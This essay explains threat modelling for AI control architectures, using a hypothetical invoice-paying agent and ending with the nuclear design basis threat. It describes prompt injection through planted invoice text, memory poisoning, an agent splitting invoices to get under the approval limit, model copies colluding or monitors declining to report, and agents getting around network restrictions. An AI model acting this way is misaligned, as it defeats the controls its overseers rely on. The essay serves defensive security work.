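# Threat models for AI control architectures: naming the attacks a gate is built to stop

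## Gates, threat lists and what a security claim depends on

An AI control architecture is the set of gates, isolation and monitoring that engineers place around an AI system so that safety does not depend only on the system behaving well. It matters most for AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending email, running programs or moving money, and software tools carry them out. No architecture protects everything from everyone, so its builders write a threat model, which states what they protect, from which attackers with which abilities, and under what assumptions. The threat list is the part of the threat model that names the attacks a gate should stop. An attacker is anyone or anything that acts against the gate, such as an outsider, an employee with a password or the AI model itself.

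### An agent that pays invoices

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent handles supplier invoices. The agent reads incoming email, matches each invoice to an order and sends a payment request to the company's payment service. The service pays requests of up to 500 euros immediately and holds larger ones until an employee approves them.

The payment service is a gate, a component that must allow an action before it can take effect. A gate differs from a monitor in timing. Software that reports an odd payment the next morning is also part of the control architecture and may help the company recover the money, but the payment has already gone out. The agent is also isolated on a machine with no connection to the bank, so only the payment service can move money.

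A trust boundary separates the components a design relies on from those it treats as possibly hostile. Here, it runs between the agent and the payment service. The payment service, the stored limit and the approval screen are on the trusted side. The incoming email and the agent's language model are on the other side, however well the model has behaved so far. One reason for not trusting the model is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the model reads to make it follow their instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other institutions, argues for drawing the boundary here. Its security argument makes no assumptions about how the model behaves or how well it resists manipulation, and the requirements are the same whether a forbidden action results from an outsider's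 trick, a model's error or a model's own misaligned objective. For example, the payment service receives the same request for 2,000 euros whether a fraudster prompted it or the agent misread a decimal point.

An assumption is a condition that the gate's claim depends on but the gate does not enforce. The invoice gate's assumptions are that the agent has no other way to pay, such as a company card saved in a browser, that the agent cannot change the limit, that the amount on the approval screen is the amount that leaves the account, and that the employee reads that amount before clicking.

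Even with all of that in place, the agent can still pay a false invoice for 480 euros. This is residual risk, the harm still possible when the gate works as claimed. If the service accepts twenty requests a day, the agent can send fraudsters nearly 10,000 euros a day without any approval. The company could add a limit on the daily total, which would interrupt its staff more often, or it could put small frauds out of scope by stating openly that it does not defend against them. The company cannot tell from the gate itself which option is right. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people wanted from it.

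### The reference monitor

The usual standard for such a gate comes from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the United States Air Force on a problem created by shared computers. Users with different security clearances wanted to work on one machine at the same time. Their programs and data then shared the same memory, and only the operating system kept them apart.

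Anderson's panel considered the defences against outsiders largely adequate. It worried instead about what it called the malicious user, a person with legitimate access who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. The panel deliberately left motive out of the term, since a foreign agent and a disgruntled clerk call for the same defence. Existing machines offered little defence against either. Their memory protection checked ordinary programs, but the operating system usually ran with the checks suspended or set to allow everything. Every part of the operating system therefore had to be correct, and operating systems had already passed 100,000 instructions.

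The remedy was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to use another program, a file or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the program's user may do, including whether the user may only read or also write. Anderson credited the underlying ideas to earlier work by Butler Lampson, Scott Graham, Peter Denning and others, and set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the concept into practice:

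- Nobody can tamper with it. If a program or a person can alter the mechanism, no one can vouch for its decisions or certify the system.
- It runs on every reference, including those that the operating system itself makes.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary, so that they can show it to be complete and correct.

The invoice gate can fail each of these requirements separately. If the agent can edit the file that stores the 500-euro limit, the gate is open to tampering. If the accounting software can also send money as refunds, and these bypass the payment service, the gate does not run on every payment. The size requirement fails if the company replaces the fixed limit with a second language model that judges whether an invoice looks genuine. No one can check all the possible answers of such a model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues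 that it has no formal specification of what it should allow, so nobody can prove that it allows the right things. The paper does accept that a reference monitor for agents may consist of several enforcement points, such as a server that filters outgoing traffic and a gateway in front of the agent's tools, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and cannot be bypassed.

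Anderson presented the idea as a hypothesis, aimed at the malicious user, and left physical security, secure communications and control over who may log on to existing technology. He wrote that a different use, setting or threat would produce a different model of what counts as secure. A gate that meets all three requirements therefore meets them relative to some threat.

Reference monitors also cannot enforce some rules exactly, as Fred Schneider explains in *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity* (2011). A monitor decides whether to block an operation based on what has happened so far in the current run. It can enforce rules of the form "this bad thing never happens" if a finite history is enough to show the bad thing. The 500-euro limit is such a rule, and so is a limit on the daily total, because the gate can add up earlier payments. But suppose the company also wants the agent's payments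 to reveal nothing about the salary file. Checking whether the amounts depend on the file requires comparing runs in which the file differs, and a monitor has access to only the current one. It could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no payments once the agent has opened the file, but that would block many harmless payments. If the threat list includes leaks of this sort, the company needs something beyond a yes-or-no gate or has to accept the blocked payments.

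Schneider describes a monitor as relocating trust. Here, the company has to trust the payment service instead of the agent. This is an improvement if the payment service is simpler and easier to check, which is why the size requirement matters as much as the other two.

### One entry in a threat list

"Protect against fraud" is too vague to build or test against. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a more exact form. Their subject is the sandbox, a bounded and instrumented environment in which people test an AI system, and they write a single threat as

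τ = (α, π, B_viol, X_target, Y_impact, V_ctrl).

The notation carries over to a gate without much change. The right-hand column below fills it in for the invoice agent.

| Symbol | What it records | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| α | The attacker's goal, knowledge and capability | A fraudster who wants payment for goods never delivered, knows that an AI agent handles invoices, and can send email but cannot log in |
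| π | The path to the boundary | A false invoice for 2,000 euros carrying planted instructions, followed by the agent's payment request |
| B_viol | The boundary the attack violates | The line between the agent and the payment service |
| X_target | The component under attack | The rule that an employee approves payments above 500 euros |
| Y_impact | The harm | The loss of 2,000 euros |
| V_ctrl | The control, the evidence that it works, and the residual risk | The payment gate; test records of held requests; false invoices of 500 euros or less |

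Changing one field can create a new entry. If the attacker is an employee who is authorized to approve payments, the same false invoice gets through even when the gate works perfectly. The company would need a different control, perhaps a second approver, and a separate entry in its threat list.

For the last field, Singh and colleagues want a record of how the control was configured and whether it was active, as well as its name, so that a reviewer can establish which boundary it defended during the run. They add that controls that depend on the same compromised part can fail together. The invoice gate has this weakness if the employee decides from a summary that the agent wrote. The agent's matching of invoice to order and the employee's approval are nominally two checks, but one false summary defeats both.

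Their own list has ten classes of threat. The attackers include the AI system under test, which may hide unsafe behaviour or try to escape its constraints, as well as outside intruders, other tenants of a shared computer, insiders and suppliers. The last is the decision-maker who reads a narrow experiment as proof that a product is safe to deploy. Some of these attackers cause harm directly, while others change the test environment or its records so that a weak control appears strong. Tampering with the evidence is easy to leave off a list for a payment gate, because the company loses no money from a doctored log until it relies on that log to raise the limit to 5,000 euros.

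### The logic of a gate's claim

Schneider hopes for general laws of the form "Defenses in class D enforce policies in class P despite attacks from class A". For a single gate with a fixed policy, the claim reduces to this:

*For every attack in set A, if assumptions S hold, the gate stops it.*

Set A is the threat list. For the invoice gate, A contains every attempt to make the agent pay more than 500 euros in one payment without approval. S contains the assumptions already named, most importantly that the agent can pay only through the payment service. Three incidents all lose the company money but have quite different implications for the claim.

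In the first case, the payment service pays out 700 euros with no approval. The attack was in A and S was true, but the gate did not stop it, so the claim is false, however many attacks the gate had stopped before. In the second, the agent pays a false invoice for 480 euros. This attack lies outside A, so the loss shows a limit of the claim but does not make it false. In the third, the agent finds a saved company card and spends 2,000 euros with it. The attack is in A, but one of the assumptions in S was false. Because the claim is conditional on S, the loss does not disprove it, but this is not a success for the gate either. The argument for putting the agent to work fails, because it needed S to actually be true in this company. A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, therefore has to support the assumptions as well as the gate.

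Singh and colleagues include the same condition in their claims, using Λ for assumptions, and give a practical reason for writing it down. A false assumption can invalidate a conclusion whether or not anyone stated it, but when assumptions are stated, readers can identify exactly which one a counterexample disproves. The company can therefore tell which assumption to strike out after the third incident.

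Karl Popper held that scientific theories evolve through counterexamples, and Imre Lakatos held the same of mathematical theorems. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) extends this view to security. When an attack refutes a company's claim, the company can repair the gate, remove the attack from A, or add an assumption that the attack violated. The last two changes make the claim true again without stopping any more attacks. They can still be honest, provided that the company publishes the new claim as a narrower one and someone else deals with the attacks it no longer covers.

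If the company never states A, it can respond to any loss by saying that the gate was not built for that attack, and nobody can show otherwise. Testers can't begin either, because they can't tell an attack the gate should stop from an ordinary payment it should let through. The same problems arise if the company can change S after a loss. For example, nobody can refute "The gate works if correctly configured" when the only sign of a wrong configuration is a successful attack. The company therefore has to describe the correct configuration beforehand, in terms that an outsider can check.

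One might read a missing A as "all attacks". One successful attack would refute that claim, but no amount of testing can establish it. Cormac Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from this asymmetry: people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure. He concludes that a claim that a set of defences is sufficient always remains open to correction, while a claim that a defence is necessary does not. To refute "no company is secure without an approval gate", someone would have to show that a company without one is secure, which no observation can do. Such a statement may be good advice, but the absence of refutations is no evidence for it.

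Stating A also makes it possible to support the security claim. If A is small, testers can try every attack in it. If A is large, they can only sample it, so a claim that holds "for every attack" also needs an argument about how the gate works. Anderson's third requirement makes such an argument feasible, because people can reason through every path of a short program that compares two numbers.

### How much a list covers

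A gate may stop nearly everything on its list and still let through a large part of what attackers try. Let c be the share of all attempts that the list covers, and b the share of those covered attempts that the gate stops. Suppose that every other attempt succeeds, whether because it lies outside A or because it breaks an assumption. The gate then stops a share bc of all attempts, and the share that gets through is

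1 − bc.

With the invented values b = 0.99 and c = 0.7, the gate stops 69.3% of all attempts and lets 30.7% through. Attempts missing from the list account for 30 of those percentage points, and listed attempts that the gate missed account for only 0.7. The other rows of this table also use invented numbers.

| Situation | b | c | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that uses only listed attacks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1% |
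| List with gaps | 0.99 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Same list, perfect gate | 1.00 | 0.70 | 30% |
| Longer list, same gate | 0.99 | 0.90 | 11% |
| Original list, half of the covered attempts moved off it | 0.99 | 0.35 | 65% |

Reports tend to give the result in the first row. Testers who draw their attacks from the threat list have set c to 1, so their result measures b but not c. Repeated attempts widen the gap between the two rows. An attacker who makes five attempts, each drawn independently from the mix in the second row, has about an 84% chance of getting through at least once, compared with about 5% for five listed attacks against the same gate.

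The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because some unlisted attempts fail on their own or the gate happens to stop them. If a share u of unlisted attempts fails in these ways, the share of all attempts that gets through is 1 − bc − u(1 − c), or about 16% for u = 0.5 and the values in the second row. The formula also counts attempts rather than the money lost, so the 31% could be a string of trivial frauds or could include one that empties the account.

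Defenders can estimate b by running tests, but they can seldom estimate c, because they would have to count all attempts, including those nobody recognised as attempts. An attack missing from the list is often missing from the log too, because the same people decided what to record. Methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, and attack trees, which map the routes to an attacker's goal, help a team find more entries but don't measure how many are still missing. Defenders can get a somewhat better estimate by letting outsiders who have not read the list attack the system and then counting how many of their attacks it already contained, though the result gives c only for those outsiders in that month.

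The value of c can change, because it depends on which attacks attackers choose. Schneider explains that defenders have limited resources and develop defences for the attacks they know about, so new kinds of attack are likely to succeed. An attacker who has learned how the gate works will send invoices for 480 euros instead of 2,000. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Improving the gate can speed up the change in c. Suppose the company raises b from 0.90 to 0.99, and attackers respond by switching to unlisted attacks often enough that c falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The share of attacks that gets through then rises from 37% to about 41%, although the gate performs better in every test of the listed attacks.

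One defence against this is to define A by what the attacker can do rather than by a list of known tricks. Cryptographers have long worked this way. A Dolev-Yao attacker can read, send, delete and modify the messages in a protocol, and a proof against that attacker covers every scheme built from those four abilities, including schemes no one has thought of yet. The invoice company can similarly define A as every request the agent can send to the payment service, whatever led the agent to send it. A then already includes any such request caused by a new style of prompt injection.

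With the wider A, the claim depends more on S, because attackers who cannot get past the payment service will look for a way around it. Schneider notes that a system's interfaces are by definition the only avenues of attack, which suggests listing them, but he also gives an example of one that designers generally overlook. Researchers found that cooling a computer's memory board makes it easier to capture the encryption keys stored there, so the room's temperature is in effect an input to the machine. The company's equivalents are more ordinary and include the saved card and the refund function. Someone has to look for them before the company can rely on the assumption that the agent has only one way to pay.

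## Ordinary threat modelling applied to an AI agent

Software teams have a standard routine for that kind of search. They draw how data moves through the system, mark the trust boundaries, go through a checklist of threats at each boundary and break the most worrying threats down into steps. Then they rank the results and start making repairs. Suppose the company now also lets its invoice agent install software packages, because the agent needs extra programs to open some suppliers' files.

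### From a drawing to a list of threats

The drawing, a data-flow diagram, shows outside parties, running programs, data stores and the flows between them. Here the outside parties are the suppliers, anyone else who can send email, the bank, the employee who approves large payments, and the public index the agent downloads packages from. The programs are the agent, the payment service and the installer. The stores are the mailbox, the order records, the log and the notes the agent keeps between sessions.

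Next, the team marks every flow that crosses a trust boundary. Email crosses one on its way into the mailbox, and payment requests cross one between the agent and the payment service. Package installation adds two more crossings, a request from the agent to the installer and a download from the public index, which hosts code by people the company doesn't know. The drawing also shows that no boundary separates installed packages from the agent's account. Once a package runs, its code has all the account's rights, including the right to request payments.

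At each crossing, the team goes through STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote at Microsoft in 1999. It is named after the initials of six kinds of threat, each of which violates one property a secure system should have.

| Threat (property at stake) | Meaning | What the team finds | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (authenticity) | Posing as another person or program | A fraudster writes as a known supplier and announces a new bank account | Change account details only after a call to the number on file |
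| Tampering (integrity) | Changing data or code without permission | Someone replaces a harmless package with a hostile version | Install only fixed versions whose signatures the installer has checked |
| Repudiation (non-repudiation) | Denying an action that nobody can prove | The agent and a clerk share a login, so nobody can show which of them ordered a payment | Give the agent its own identity and a log it cannot edit |
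| Information disclosure (confidentiality) | Revealing data to someone with no right to it | Planted text leads the agent to copy contracts into a reply | Limit who can receive the agent's mail and attachments |
| Denial of service (availability) | Making a service unusable | Thousands of false invoices fill the approval queue | Limit the number of invoices per sender |
| Elevation of privilege (authorization) | Gaining rights that nobody granted | An installed package uses the agent's account to request payments | Run packages under a separate account with no access to mail or payments |

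The team then ranks the findings by rough likelihood and damage. The false bank account goes near the top because it takes one email and could divert every later payment to that supplier. The team can deal with the flood of invoices later, since it delays some payments by a day.

A company also has to decide who is responsible for dealing with each threat. The AI Exchange, an open guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends settling this and then checking that outside firms deal with the threats assigned to them. For example, if the company only rents a model, the model maker is responsible for dealing with poisoned training data, although the company still suffers from the results. The company then has to accept whatever risk remains after the chosen controls are in place.

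The quality of the threat list depends on the system diagram. For example, the team will find the company card saved in the browser only if the diagram includes the browser.

### One threat as a tree

A STRIDE entry doesn't show how an attacker could carry out a threat, so teams map the routes with attack trees, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier made popular in 1999. The attacker's goal is the root, and the branches below it are the conditions that would achieve it. The attacker needs only one branch at some points and all of them at others. The tree below breaks down the package threat, with invented estimates of how many days of work each step would take an attacker.

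**Goal: a hostile package runs on the agent's machine (any one branch is enough)**

- Send it through the agent (both steps needed)
  - Get the agent to request it, for example with planted text: 1 day
  - Get it past the installer: 0 days with no check, 20 days if the company keeps a list of approved packages
- Take over a package that the company already uses: 15 days
- Break into the server that holds the approved packages: 10 days, and possible only once that server exists

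When the attacker needs every branch, we add their times together, and when any one branch is enough, we take the shortest. Without an approved list, reaching the goal takes min(1 + 0, 15) = 1 day. With the list, it takes min(1 + 20, 15, 10) = 10 days. Adding the list makes the attack take ten times as long, but it also creates the 10-day branch, which is now the fastest. A team that redraws the tree after each repair will notice the new branch.

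Engineers who study accidents use similar diagrams, called fault trees, to calculate the chance of a failure from the chances of its causes. This method works poorly for attacks because attackers choose their branch after looking at the defences. Analysts therefore tend to compare the cost of each branch with what a given attacker can afford. The costs above are for a human attacker, which matters below.

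### What the catalogues add

STRIDE is older than today's language models and does not mention that an email can carry instructions to the program that reads it. OWASP and the US non-profit research organisation MITRE keep catalogues that cover attacks of this kind.

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Prompt injection still ranks first. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the next two are disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. The other seven are supply-chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the stores from which a model retrieves text, and careless handling of model output.

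Earlier editions relied mainly on what practitioners were seeing. For this one, the project checked experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). In the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, says the opinions and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. This gives the invoice company a reason to cut its agent's permissions before buying a better filter for incoming mail. But a model that concealed its actions well would seldom appear in incident records, so a low rank for that threat would be weak evidence that the threat is small.

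*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list for agents. Several entries are familiar threats in a new setting, such as stolen credentials, poisoned tools and unexpected code execution. Others would be easy to miss with STRIDE alone. Memory poisoning, for example, works with a long delay. An email in March leaves a note in the agent's memory that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent applies it to an invoice in May. In another entry, the agent persuades an employee to approve something harmful by explaining it confidently. No STRIDE category fits this well, because nobody has impersonated anyone or gained new permissions, and the approval is genuine. The tenth entry, rogue agents, covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action.

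MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the goals an attacker is trying to achieve. Release 2026.07 has sixteen tactics, from reconnaissance and initial access to exfiltration (the theft of data) and impact. One of the newest is lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one system to another. According to its entry, agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

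Each technique also has a maturity grade, which MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. The grades help a team decide what to fix first, though a "feasible" technique may be just as dangerous as a "realized" one, only newer.

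The catalogue can also show where attacks overlap. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works without continuous human oversight, to look for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. In an attack tree, a chokepoint is a step shared by many routes, so one fix there blocks several routes.

### The agent as attacker

All sixteen ATLAS tactics describe an adversary who acts on AI systems or on the machines and data around them. In all of them, the agent is a target to break into, mislead or steal from. A gate's threat list also has to include the agent as an attacker.

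*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning here a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It separates risks partly by who has bad intentions, which is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. DeepMind hopes to prevent misalignment through training, but also prepares for training to fail by treating the model as an untrusted insider. The paper considers how to limit the damage if a model were misaligned, without claiming that current models are.

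The invoice agent is an insider. The fraudster has to find a way in, but the agent already has an account, reads the mail and sends requests that the payment service is supposed to accept. Many of the usual defences try to stop an attacker from gaining that access, so they do not help here. Checking the sender's identity does not help either, because the request comes from the agent. The gate can base its decision only on the requested action and what happened before it.

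An agent can cause harm without any hostile intent. Suppose a manager tells the agent to get every invoice paid by Friday, and one for 2,000 euros is waiting for approval from an employee who is on holiday. The agent could split it into four payments of 500 euros, which the payment service makes immediately. Nobody has planted any text, the supplier is real and the agent has done what it was told, yet the approval rule has failed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes this problem as harm from a combination of authorized actions. A team that applies STRIDE to one request at a time can easily overlook it, since each of the four payments is within the rules.

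Whether this counts as misalignment depends on whether the agent knew that the company wanted large invoices to go through approval. Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of knowing, which would probably cover this case. If the agent did not know, it made a mistake, and they leave mistakes out of their paper because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. The difference does not matter for the threat list, because an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task will try some of the same routes as an agent that wants to steal. The entry should therefore describe what the agent does, here splitting an invoice to stay under the limit, and the gate should add up the payments on each invoice.

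The attacker's skill is also less stable than in ordinary threat modelling. A fraudster improves over months or years, but the company may replace the agent's model overnight. In the attack tree, breaking into the package server took ten days of human work. If a new model can do it in an hour, the ranking is wrong even though no control on that branch has changed. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not jump by large amounts without a comparable increase in computing power and research effort, so they can prepare for the next few steps in capability without defending against arbitrarily capable systems. The company can use the same assumption only if it tracks which model it is running and repeats the analysis when the model changes.

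Another difference is that the company may run many copies of its attacker. Ten copies with a daily limit of 1,000 euros each can together spend 10,000 euros a day. Copies can also weaken a second check. Suppose one copy reviews another's requests, and each would miss 1% of the bad ones. If their errors were independent, only 0.01% would get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, 1% get past both and the second check adds nothing. Deliberate cooperation would be worse. Shah and colleagues want any argument that relies on AI monitors to consider that the monitors may also be misaligned and choose not to report what they see. Agents have already communicated across supposedly separate runs, in an OpenAI test environment in July 2026.

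### A claim to test

The company also has an advantage in defending against its own agent. It can watch the agent attempt a few hundred attacks, which it can't do with a fraudster. Shah and colleagues call this a control evaluation. A red team (people who play the attacker) prompts or retrains the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the real damage, then counts how often it succeeds. Retraining matters because a well-behaved model would otherwise pass the test by not trying, and the company wants to know whether the gate would stop it if it did try.

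With that option available, the company can write a different kind of entry. Ordinary threat modelling would end the package threat with a repair such as "keep a list of approved packages", which someone marks as done. The gate's entry could read:

*No request from the agent, running the current model in up to ten copies, gets an unapproved package to run, provided that the agent has no other way to download software and cannot edit the approved list.*

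As with the payment gate's claim, a single successful attack under these conditions refutes this one. A record that a repair is done can't be refuted this way, and it stays unchanged even after a model upgrade has made the repair useless.

Testing also puts a number on what the company has learned. If a red team makes *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate *p* could still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

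(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failed attempts, the company can therefore say the success rate is probably below 1%. Even at that rate, a hostile agent that made 500 attempts in a year would succeed about five times. To show that the expected number of successes is probably no more than one, the company would need about 1,500 failed attempts in testing.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but as Shah and colleagues point out, a model that understands it is being judged may behave differently. In principle, it could also misbehave only when it receives an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Training the model to attack during the test removes much of this problem, but the result still understates the threat if the training fails to bring out everything the model can do. Passing the test also supports the claim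 only for that model and configuration.

Researchers have listed many more threats to agents than they have tested. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 22 experimental ones that had published code, prompts or data. Most of the tests attacked a single agent through its prompts, memory or tools. Long-running attacks and complex groups of agents received less attention, and few studies tested defences against adaptive attacks. The sample leaves out experiments without public materials, so it may miss some of this work.

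Chu reaches a similar result with a different sample of 116 papers. None of the benchmarks (standard sets of tests) in the sample covers attacks that build up across sessions or lie hidden in a model's training. Chu classified all the papers alone, so the counts are rough. Still, both surveys find the least evidence in areas that matter when the agent itself is the attacker. A company that copies its threat list from a catalogue will probably have to design tests for those areas itself.

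### The case that existing methods are enough

A security engineer could fairly reply that none of this is new. Operating systems have long treated every program as possibly hostile, so the kernel, the core of the system, must safely handle any request a program can make. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies the same standard to anything an agent can reach, because the model might attack the gate itself. If the gate meets this standard, the company does not need to know how skilled the model is or what its goals are, and it can treat ten copies of the model as it would any ten programs. If an agent splits invoices to get around a rule, the rule was badly written and needs to be improved. Repeated testing isn't new either, since engineers routinely run programs on millions of random inputs to find flaws.

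Where comparing an AI agent to a program seems too narrow, we can compare it to an employee. Banks guard against staff who might misuse their legitimate access by using separate identities, narrow permissions, logs and second signatures, and Shah and colleagues recommend much the same for AI systems. Agents are easier to control than people in one respect. A human programmer needs to use a wide range of websites, but a company could let a coding agent read the internet while letting it send data only to a short list of approved sites.

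*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and matches each to violations of established security principles, such as granting only the permissions a task needs or controlling where sensitive information can flow. All eleven involved a failure to control information flow. The matches are good evidence that the principles describe what went wrong, but weaker evidence that following them would have stopped the attacks, because the researchers chose the cases and classified them afterwards. All eleven also involved outside attackers, so they provide little evidence about an agent with aims of its own.

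The paper also answers the objection that sufficiently capable models will find a way through any such system. It traces the July 2026 incident, in which agents got around network restrictions, to a shared service that the restrictions did not fully cover, and argues that one incomplete barrier does not prove that barriers in general cannot hold. It adds that explicit rules have three advantages as models improve. People can explain each decision by pointing to a rule. They can check the rules and the mechanism against a specification, which is more thorough than testing known attacks. They can also tighten the rules without weakening existing protections. If the company removes a package from the approved list, the gate still refuses everything it refused before, as long as it still works correctly. Retraining a model to resist one attack does not guarantee this.

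This is a strong argument against the view that containment is hopeless in principle, but it does not establish whether the invoice company's own package server will withstand the next model. The paper acknowledges that complete barriers are difficult to build and validate, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services. The claim made for the gate therefore assumes that enforcement is correct, and if it is not, a more capable model is more likely to find the flaw.

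Agents fit the existing methods imperfectly. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the necessary permissions once. An agent receives its task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the work proceeds. A clerk would understand "Pay what we owe, but nothing suspicious", but reliably turning that instruction into rules a gate can enforce is an unsolved research problem. The comparison with employees is also limited. Dismissal and prosecution deter people, and two clerks seldom make exactly the same mistakes, but the same may not be true of agents. Shah and colleagues call their thinking on security against misaligned AI particularly tentative.

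Both sides would build much the same gate, but they differ over what the company needs to know about the model behind it. That depends on how much harm the permitted actions can do. If the agent may install only approved packages, and these run without access to mail or money, even a hostile and highly skilled agent can do little through the installer. Existing methods then cover most of the problem, and that claim still holds after a change of model, provided its assumptions do. For payments, however, the gate lets small false invoices through, so the losses depend partly on how the model behaves and how easily outsiders can mislead it. The company has to measure both for every model it installs.

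## The nuclear design basis threat

The invoice company writes its own threat list and bears most of the loss if the list is wrong. If attackers damaged a nuclear power plant, people living nearby would bear much of the loss, so in the United States the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian plants, writes the list. The NRC calls it the design basis threat and defines it as a general description of the potential attackers a plant's defences must be able to stop. NRC regulations have included one since 1979.

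The term "design basis threat" comes from engineering. A plant's designers choose the largest earthquake it must withstand and accept that a larger one could damage it. A design basis threat sets the same kind of limit for attackers, but attackers can learn the limit and exceed it on purpose.

### The attackers in the rule

The rule covers radiological sabotage, which means damaging a site so that it releases radiation, and the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon. Power plants defend against sabotage. Two fuel factories in Virginia and Tennessee, which handle weapons-usable material, have to defend against both. The table summarises the sabotage threat from eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, the government's online text of the rule as of July 2026.

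| Part of the threat | What the public rule describes | Missing from the public rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assault | Groups or individuals with military skills who are willing to kill or die, know which equipment to attack, and use force, stealth or deception at one or more entry points | The number of attackers |
| Equipment | Automatic weapons, silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water | Exact types and quantities |
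| Inside help | Someone who passes on information, disables alarms, lets attackers in or joins the fighting | The number of helpers and the jobs they hold |
| Internal threat | Only the words "an internal threat" | Everything else |
| Vehicle bombs | A bomb in a land vehicle or a boat, possibly timed to coincide with an assault | The size of the bomb |
| Cyber attack | Only the words "a cyber attack" | The attacker's skill, access and aims |

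The nuclear design basis threat includes insiders twice, as helpers to outsiders and as threats in their own right. An AI agent with its own account resembles the second kind. Rules for AI laboratories also describe attackers by ability, sorting them into tiers.

The exact numbers are secret because someone who knew how many attackers a plant's guard force is sized to defeat could recruit more. The NRC withholds the details of its more serious inspection findings for a similar reason.

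The full list of attacks a plant must be able to stop is secret, so it is harder for outsiders to check the claim that the plant can stop them. The NRC, the plants and the people who stage mock attacks know the list and can test against it. But if a dozen attackers got past the guards at a plant, the public could not tell whether the guards had failed to stop a listed attack or the attackers had been stronger than any on the list. Auditors with security clearance can partly solve this problem.

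### From intelligence to rule

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009) describes how governments can produce a design basis threat. Intelligence and police agencies first assess which hostile groups exist and what they can do. The authority in charge then sets aside groups with no plausible interest in nuclear sites and turns the rest into a composite attacker with particular weapons and skills. Finally, it adjusts the result for policy reasons, such as cost. It consults other agencies and the plant operators throughout.

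Intelligence analysts can judge whether a group could obtain a certain weapon. Whether a private guard force should have to defeat attackers carrying it is a policy decision, because extra guards cost money and going without them leaves people at risk.

In the United States, the attacks of September 2001 led to a long revision of the design basis threat. In April 2003, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first ordered existing plants to defend against a stronger threat. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, sued because the NRC had changed the rule without following the rulemaking procedures the law requires. According to Public Citizen, the case became moot when the NRC agreed to follow them. The NRC published a proposed rule in November 2005.

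Congress had meanwhile passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the NRC to consider twelve factors and finish within 18 months. The factors included large explosive devices, modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The proposed changes included attackers working in several teams, attackers willing to die, boats, and a vehicle bomb combined with another assault (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

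In March 2007, the NRC published a final rule that turned requirements similar to those in its 2003 orders into a general regulation, drawing on what it had learned from applying the orders. The rule also made cyber attack an explicit part of the design basis threat. Issuing orders first let the NRC strengthen security quickly, but the public could comment only after plants had spent money complying.

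### The dispute over cost

In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC's process for arriving at the 2003 list was generally logical and well defined. The number of attackers broadly matched what the NRC's threat analysts had first recommended, but some other parts of the list did not. The analysts had changed some of their recommendations after hearing from the nuclear industry, which objected to certain weapons, among other things.

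NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. GAO did not show that industry pressure had caused them, but it concluded that the process made it appear that the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat itself. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, read GAO's report more harshly, telling Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that it detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on the NRC.

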